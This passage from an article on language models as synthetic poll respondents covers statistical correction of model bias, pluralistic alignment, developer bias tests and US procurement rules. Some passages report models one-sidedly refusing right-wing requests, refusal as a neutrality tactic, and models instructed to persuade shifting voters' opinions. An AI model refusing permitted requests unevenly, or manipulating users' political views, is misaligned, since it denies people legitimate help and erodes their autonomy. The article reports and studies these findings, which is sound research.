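The first sum covers the *N* personas and the second covers the *n* people interviewed. Each *f* is a prediction and each *y* is a real answer, with 1 for support and 0 for opposition. The standard error is

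√[Var(*f*) ÷ *N* + Var(*y* − *f*) ÷ *n*]

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026) write in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that it follows the same logic as the difference estimator, a much older survey tool.

The method works however strongly the model leans, as long as the lean is the same in both sets of predictions. In the example, the pollster can also start from the 49% support for the policy among the 500 real people surveyed. The model predicts 61% support in this sample and 60% in the population, which suggests that the sample is slightly more supportive than the public, so the pollster subtracts one point to get 48%. The model's 12-point skew cancels out because the calculation uses only the difference between its two predictions.

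The pollster's gain in precision depends on how often the model is wrong about individuals. Suppose it wrongly predicts support for 17% of the 500 people and wrongly predicts opposition for 5%, which gives the net error of 12 points. The differences between answers and predictions then have a variance of 0.17 + 0.05 − 0.12², or 0.2056, compared with 0.49 × 0.51, or 0.2499, for the human answers alone.

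With these figures, the correction lowers the standard error from 2.24 points to 2.09, so the 500 interviews give the same precision as about 574 would without it. An unlimited number of personas would raise that equivalent to only about 608, because the model's mistakes about individuals would remain.

A slightly worse model would make the corrected estimate less precise than one from the interviews alone, though still free of skew. The best model in Shor and colleagues' study got 28% of individual answers wrong. If the model in the example did the same, with the same net error of 12 points, the corrected estimate from 500 interviews would be only as precise as one from about 450 interviews without the model, so the pollster would do better to ignore the model.

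### Giving the model less weight

Researchers can avoid this loss by multiplying every prediction by a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate uses only the human answers, and at 1 it is the full correction. The best weight depends on how closely the predictions and answers vary together. In the original example it is about 0.56, which gives an estimate of 48.4% and makes the 500 interviews as informative as about 730 without predictions.

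That example is generous to the model, because the correlation between its predictions and the individual answers is 0.58. Suchecki and Florès found correlations of only 0.26 to 0.28 on European attitude questions. Wei and Zhu give a simple rule for the effective number of interviews when the model's predictions cover a very large population:

effective interviews ≈ *n* ÷ (1 − *R*²)

*R*² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions account for. With a correlation of 0.27, *R*² is about 0.07, so 500 interviews combined with the predictions would give about as precise an estimate as 540 interviews alone.

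Tests on real surveys have produced similarly small gains in precision. Krsteski and colleagues used answers from 100 people to correct the models' answers to the two Pew questions and a question about diet. Without correction, the four ways of generating answers were off by an average of 35% to 86%. Correction with a well-chosen weight reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. The added precision was equivalent to 1% to 7% more interviews on average, and 14% in the best single case.

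The choice of weight mattered a lot. When the researchers gave the model full weight, the 100 interviews were worth only 57 to 68. They also found that a researcher with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them to correct the model's errors rather than to train it.

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from the General Social Survey and a national health survey, using census data for the traits of the wider population. Conventional statistical models, which learn from earlier survey answers, made the samples as informative as samples about 7% to 12% larger. Language models added less. The gains were generally smaller for opinions than for health. Pollsters who already weight their samples by party, education and past vote may gain even less, because those weights use much of the same information.

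The accuracy of the corrected estimate therefore comes almost entirely from the human answers. A political lean makes it dangerous to use a model without them, but once a pollster has them, the model's usefulness is limited mainly by how poorly it predicts individual people's answers.

Bang and colleagues instead count a model's prediction as if it came from extra respondents. If the model in the example counted as 49 people, the pooled result would be (500 × 49% + 49 × 60%) ÷ 549, or 50%. Pooling reduces the average error over many questions, but if a model consistently leans liberal, it also moves every contested result slightly to the left.

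### What the correction assumes

The 500 people have to represent the same population as the personas. If the model's errors differ by party, a politically unbalanced sample gives the wrong correction. Suppose the public is half Democrats and half Republicans, and the model overstates support by 4 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans. The right correction is 12 points. If Democrats make up 60% of the sample, the measured error is 10.4 points, and the corrected estimate is 49.6% instead of 48%.

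In the same example, a correction for the whole public does not fix the results for each party. Subtracting 12 points from each group's estimate would leave the Republican estimate 8 points too high and the Democratic estimate 8 points too low. A pollster who wants party results needs enough interviews to measure the error in each party.

The pollster also has to use the same model, prompt and list of traits for the interviewed people as for the personas, because an update to the model between the two steps could change its lean. The 500 answers must not be in the model's training data, since it would then predict those people's answers unusually well and the measured error would be too small. The correction relies on the human answers being accurate, so it cannot fix errors caused by a badly worded question or people's reluctance to admit an opinion.

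### Why a correction may fail on another question

Measuring a model's lean once and subtracting it from every later poll doesn't work, because the lean varies too much from one question to the next. In Sun and colleagues' study, synthetic Republicans were 34 points too liberal on racial diversity but 17 points too conservative on guns. Subtracting 34 points from the gun result would push their support for stricter rules below zero.

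Candidates present the same problem. A correction learned from Harris's favourability in 2024 would have pushed the predictions for Trump far too low.

Bang and colleagues worked out when a correction should carry over. Suppose a model's errors on two questions are typically the same size and have a correlation of ρ. If a researcher subtracts the known error on one question from the prediction for the other, the model's worth in respondents changes by a factor of

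1 ÷ [2(1 − ρ)]

At a correlation of 0.8, the correction makes the prediction as accurate as surveying 2.5 times as many respondents. At 0.5, it has no effect, and below that it makes the prediction worse.

A model's errors for the public and for a group on the same question are similar enough that a poll of the public can help correct the estimate for the group. Suppose a model predicts 60% support among the public and 40% among Republicans, and a poll finds 48% among the public. The researcher keeps the predicted difference of 20 points and estimates 28% for Republicans. In Bang and colleagues' tests on 246 questions from a weekly American poll, this correction made Claude Fable 5.2's estimates worth the answers of 116 members of a group, up from 27. Putting the real result for the public in the prompt raised that number to 163.

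Results from other questions helped less. When the researchers put the real results for half of a survey in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for the other half were worth about 50 respondents, up from 31. The gain was greatest when the prompt included a question from the same set, such as a rating of another politician. Without one, the four models that benefited most gained 28% to 41%, and the other nine gained 2% to 19%. Adding other pollsters' results from the same week made hardly any difference.

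Gong and colleagues had some success predicting the size of the errors from only the question's wording and the group. On questions they had not used to fit their statistical model, they accounted for 53% of the variation in the overall distance, but only 27% of the variation in the error of the mean. For persona answers, the same approach did worse than assuming an average error every time. A pollster can use these forecasts to identify predictions that are likely to be poor, but can't use them to correct those predictions because they don't give the direction of the error.

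Such warnings can still help a pollster decide which questions need more interviews. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past pairs of human and model answers to predict how much variance will remain on each new question after correction. If two questions matter equally and cost the same to ask, the number of interviews should be proportional to the square root of that variance, so a question with four times the variance gets twice as many people. This method achieved 61% to 79% of the gain possible if the pollster knew the variance in advance.

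Correction can also start from what people have written, without a survey. Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, used a language model to infer social media users' likely traits and votes from their accounts before the 2020 presidential election. They then adjusted the results to each state's population using a statistical model with an extra term for the severe bias in who posts about politics online. Their estimates were about as accurate as those of polling aggregators such as FiveThirtyEight. The language model classified real people's posts instead of generating survey answers, so the correction dealt mainly with an unrepresentative sample. A political lean in the model could still affect the results if it misread conservatives' posts more often than liberals', although its labels generally agreed with those of human raters.

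## Whether a model's answers should match the public's

A model that stands in for the public in a poll should match the distribution of the public's answers, because that is what the pollster is trying to estimate. A pollster who corrects a model with real interviews treats the public's answers as the truth. If 48% of adults support a policy and 60% of synthetic respondents do, the model's estimate is wrong, however good the case for the policy.

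Researchers disagree about whether an assistant's answers should match the public's. If someone asks ChatGPT whether the death penalty is just, they want help with the question, not the opinion of a randomly chosen American.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect people's differing views. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a target population does. Under steerable pluralism, it takes on whatever perspective someone specifies. Under Overton pluralism, it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable.

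Models used as synthetic survey respondents should match the population. They need distributional pluralism, because any error in the proportions of their answers is an error in the poll, and steerability, so that they can answer as Republicans as well as Democrats. Overton pluralism would be useless for this purpose, because a respondent who lists every reasonable opinion has not answered the question. For an assistant, though, it may be the most useful of the three kinds of pluralism.

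### The case for the average citizen

Motoki and colleagues found that GPT-4's "average American" was too far left. They argue that such a departure from the public's values can distort public debate and deepen social divisions. Small choices of words can change opinions; a 2023 study they cite, by Djourelova, found that support for restrictive immigration policies fell after the Associated Press banned the term "illegal immigrant". They also doubt that labels and warnings protect readers. In one study they cite, AI-generated text influenced readers as much as human text did, even when readers knew its source. In another, 69% of students in a Harvard computer science course felt confident that AI-generated answers were accurate, despite a warning to think critically. Journalists use these tools too, so a political lean could reach people who never use a chatbot.

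Another argument for this standard is democratic. If a model has to lean in some direction, the public arguably has a better claim to choose that direction than the staff of a few companies do.

In a randomised experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy issue with a model to test whether models change people's minds. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. The shift came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. These moved opinions by over 10 points more than ordinary conversations did. The researchers detected no effect in the ordinary conversations, and their results rule out even the smallest shift they had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

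The experiment can't show what effects years of use might have, or what happens when journalists write with a model. But it suggests that a model instructed to persuade is more dangerous than one with a liberal default, and matching the default answers to the public's would not remove that danger.

Motoki and colleagues' evidence on images supports treating both sides alike, which is a different standard from the one they start with. They relate ChatGPT's one-sided refusals of right-wing requests to the First Amendment and to the fairness doctrine, a former rule that required American broadcasters to cover public issues in a balanced way. Both are reasons to let each side speak, whatever its share of the population. A model that draws the pictures each side requests meets this standard even if only 20% of Americans hold one of the views.

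### Objections to the public as a standard

Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and warn developers not to optimise for it indiscriminately, because a model that represented human opinion perfectly might also reproduce human prejudices. They also don't want models that can represent only a narrow set of opinions. They think the dataset's alignment scores are useful for noticing when a model misrepresents a group. Other researchers have since treated the dataset as a test on which models should score well, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists it as one of two widely used benchmarks for distributional alignment.

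Adapting a model's answers to each user's own group would not resolve the question, because models that are easy to steer could worsen polarisation and create echo chambers, as Santurkar and colleagues point out.

In *The Ethico-Political Universe of ChatGPT*, Martin argues more generally that the public expects developers to make their models both ethical and unbiased, but that perhaps every ethical rule worth stating has opponents. A model that follows any such rule therefore takes a side. Martin concludes that trying to make ChatGPT ethical gave it a left-wing position.

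This is a strong objection to demanding that a model never take sides, but a weaker one to demanding that it rarely do so, because some rules are far more contested than others. Almost nobody objects if an assistant refuses to help plan a murder, while a rule about how to discuss abortion will offend millions. The argument shows that ethical rules must lean some way, but not that they must lean left. A model that matched the public would still be taking a side, since "defer to the majority" is itself an ethical rule that many people reject.

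Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias". In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. A simulated poll can be biased because there is a true figure to compare it with. An assistant's answers would have to be compared with political neutrality, which has no agreed definition. They therefore describe a model's ideology as the pattern of positions it expresses. This lets them report that a model answers to the left of strong Democrats without deciding what positions it should take.

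Even the "average citizen" can describe very different voters. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 20% of voters hold ideologically consistent views. A voter can end up in the middle by having no opinions, moderate opinions, or a mix of strong opinions from both sides. Three models that copied these three voters could get the same average score, but users would experience them very differently.

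A standard can be useful even if nobody can fully meet it. Fisher and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), accept that complete neutrality is out of reach but follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which views flourish. A developer can try not to favour a side, but a widely used assistant will probably affect public debate whatever it does, so nobody can fully resolve Motoki and colleagues' concern.

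### Three questions with different kinds of answer

Whether an assistant should match the public depends partly on the question. One theme in the Pew quiz that Motoki and colleagues used is the choice between a bigger government with more services and a smaller one with fewer, which is a question of values. The public is split on whether human activity is the main cause of global warming, but the correct answer is yes. Most Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people in the 1950s, and a large majority now approve.

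The table shows how three ways of answering would score on each question. The public's answers are invented for the example.

| Question | The public's answers | Most common answer every time | Answers in the public's proportions | Correct or now accepted answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of government | 52% bigger, 48% smaller | 0.52 | 1 | None exists |
| Human activity as the main cause of warming | 60% yes, 40% no | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
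| Interracial marriage, in the 1950s | 10% approve, 90% disapprove | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |

A model simulating a poll should give each answer in the same proportion as the public does. A historian simulating opinion in the 1950s needs 90% of the synthetic respondents to disapprove of interracial marriage, and a pollster needs to know about the 40% of people who are wrong about global warming.

The question about government is the best case for having an assistant match the public's distribution of answers. If a million users ask, about 520,000 will get one answer and 480,000 the other, so the model leaves the balance of opinion roughly as it was. Always giving the most common answer would give every user the view of a narrow majority. But a user learns little from an answer chosen at random, and someone who asks twice may get opposite recommendations.

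On factual questions that many people get wrong, a model can raise its alignment score by copying the public's mistakes. On global warming, for example, an assistant that answered in the same proportions as the public would misinform four in ten users. One that always answered correctly would score only 0.60, and its score would fall to 0.30 if half as many people knew the answer.

The marriage question illustrates Santurkar and colleagues' point about prejudice. A model that matches today's public gets it right, but only because the public has changed its mind. In the 1950s, the same standard would have favoured a disapproving answer, and matching the public doesn't show us which of today's majority opinions people will later reject.

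Defenders of matching the public's answers can reply that developers can't identify the public's moral errors. The staff of a technology company in the 1950s would probably have shared the prejudices of the time. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants developers to overrule the public, but it is a better reason for models to give fewer verdicts on moral questions than for them to give the majority's verdict.

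### Laying out the views, or declining to answer

An assistant can explain the main views on a question and let the user decide, without choosing an answer itself. On the size of government, explaining the views tells people far more than a one-word reply would, and the assistant can add that Americans are about evenly divided. Public opinion is then information for the user rather than a rule for the model's own answers.

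Many assistants already practice something like Overton pluralism, which means presenting several defensible views in a reply. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites a 2024 suggestion that ordinary training is compatible with this approach, since longer replies typically include several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a separate 2024 call to move from matching distributions to presenting several defensible views, and trains small models to do so.

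This approach still requires judgement. Giving both sides equal space on the cause of global warming would mislead the user. In the 1950s, an overview of acceptable views on interracial marriage would have given disapproval a prominent place. Sorensen and colleagues' definition covers only "reasonable" answers, so someone has to decide which answers qualify, and that decision can raise the same disputes about bias.

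The remaining option is to decline to answer. Fisher and colleagues list this among eight ways to approximate neutrality, along with presenting reasonable views, being open about a model's leanings, and relying on a variety of models instead of making each one neutral. According to *Embracing Contradiction*, they tested these techniques on nine models with 7,314 political queries. Refusing was perfectly safe but not very useful, while presenting several views was fair but risked overloading people with information.

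Santurkar and colleagues argue that any response, even a refusal, conveys an opinion. An assistant that declined to say whether people of different races should be allowed to marry would imply that the question was still open.

When a model lays out the views or declines to choose, it gives no survey answer to compare with the public's distribution. The usual method of reading letter probabilities can hide this. Suppose a model puts 98% of its probability on refusing the question about government, 1.5% on "bigger" and 0.5% on "smaller". Leaving out the refusal, as Santurkar and colleagues do, gives 75% and 25%, and an alignment score of 0.77 with the public in the example, even though the model would choose one of these answers only 2% of the time.

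### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

The two developers that have published detailed tests of political bias don't use the public's answers as their yardstick. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass for covering only a narrow slice of everyday use. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics instead, with five versions of each that ranged from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of its own models, then graded the replies for five kinds of bias:

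- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

Under these rules, a model that gave its own opinions in exactly the same proportions as the public would get a perfect alignment score but lose marks for each opinion it gave.

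On a scale of political bias from 0 to 1, where lower is better, OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were less objective when answering charged liberal questions than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, but that figure includes replies about recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of bias in political conversations. In the Washington Post's test, the later GPT-5.5 still gave mostly one-sided answers.

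Anthropic tests whether a model treats opposing political requests alike. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as one request to argue for the Democratic approach to health care and another to argue for the Republican approach. A grading model checks whether both replies are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. It separately checks whether the model refuses and whether the replies acknowledge opposing views.

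| Model | Even-handed (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, including its own. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic says there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and that other measures might give quite different results. Anthropic mentions public opinion only as a possible way to decide how much each topic should count.

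Even-handedness and representativeness can conflict. If 80% of Americans support a policy, Anthropic's test still requires equally good arguments for and against it, while a representative model would express support 80% of the time.

Another possible standard is whether users perceive a political slant in a model's answers. This would let the public judge the answers without requiring them to match public opinion. In a study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, which Harrison (2025) describes for Stanford's business school, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant when models discussed contentious topics.

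### What the US government asks for

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed that July, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means being nonpartisan and not manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

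The order does not mention survey results, and under the truth-seeking principle they cannot be a general standard for a model's answers. A model that gave the public's mistaken answers on global warming 40% of the time would violate that principle.

Under the neutrality principle, developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. An unintended lean that a model picked up from its training text would not obviously break the rule against intentional encoding, but it might still conflict with the requirement to be a neutral tool.

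Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued guidance on the order that December. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) tells agencies to request at least four things from vendors: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies that want more can ask for the results of bias tests. His example is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics, which is close to Anthropic's method. He sets no passing score and does not ask for a comparison with public opinion. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

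Agencies have since turned the principles into purchasing rules. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance that applies both principles to its own purchases. On 20 October, the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language for the principles and told them compliance was mandatory, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

By contrast, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" from its new contract clause, along with the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

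That change followed objections to a June draft. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations had argued that nobody could measure compliance with undefined standards such as "ideological neutrality", and that an administration could use them to press developers into changing their models for political reasons. The final clause only partly addresses this objection, because the government can still run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", add other factors of its choosing, and suspend a model at any time.
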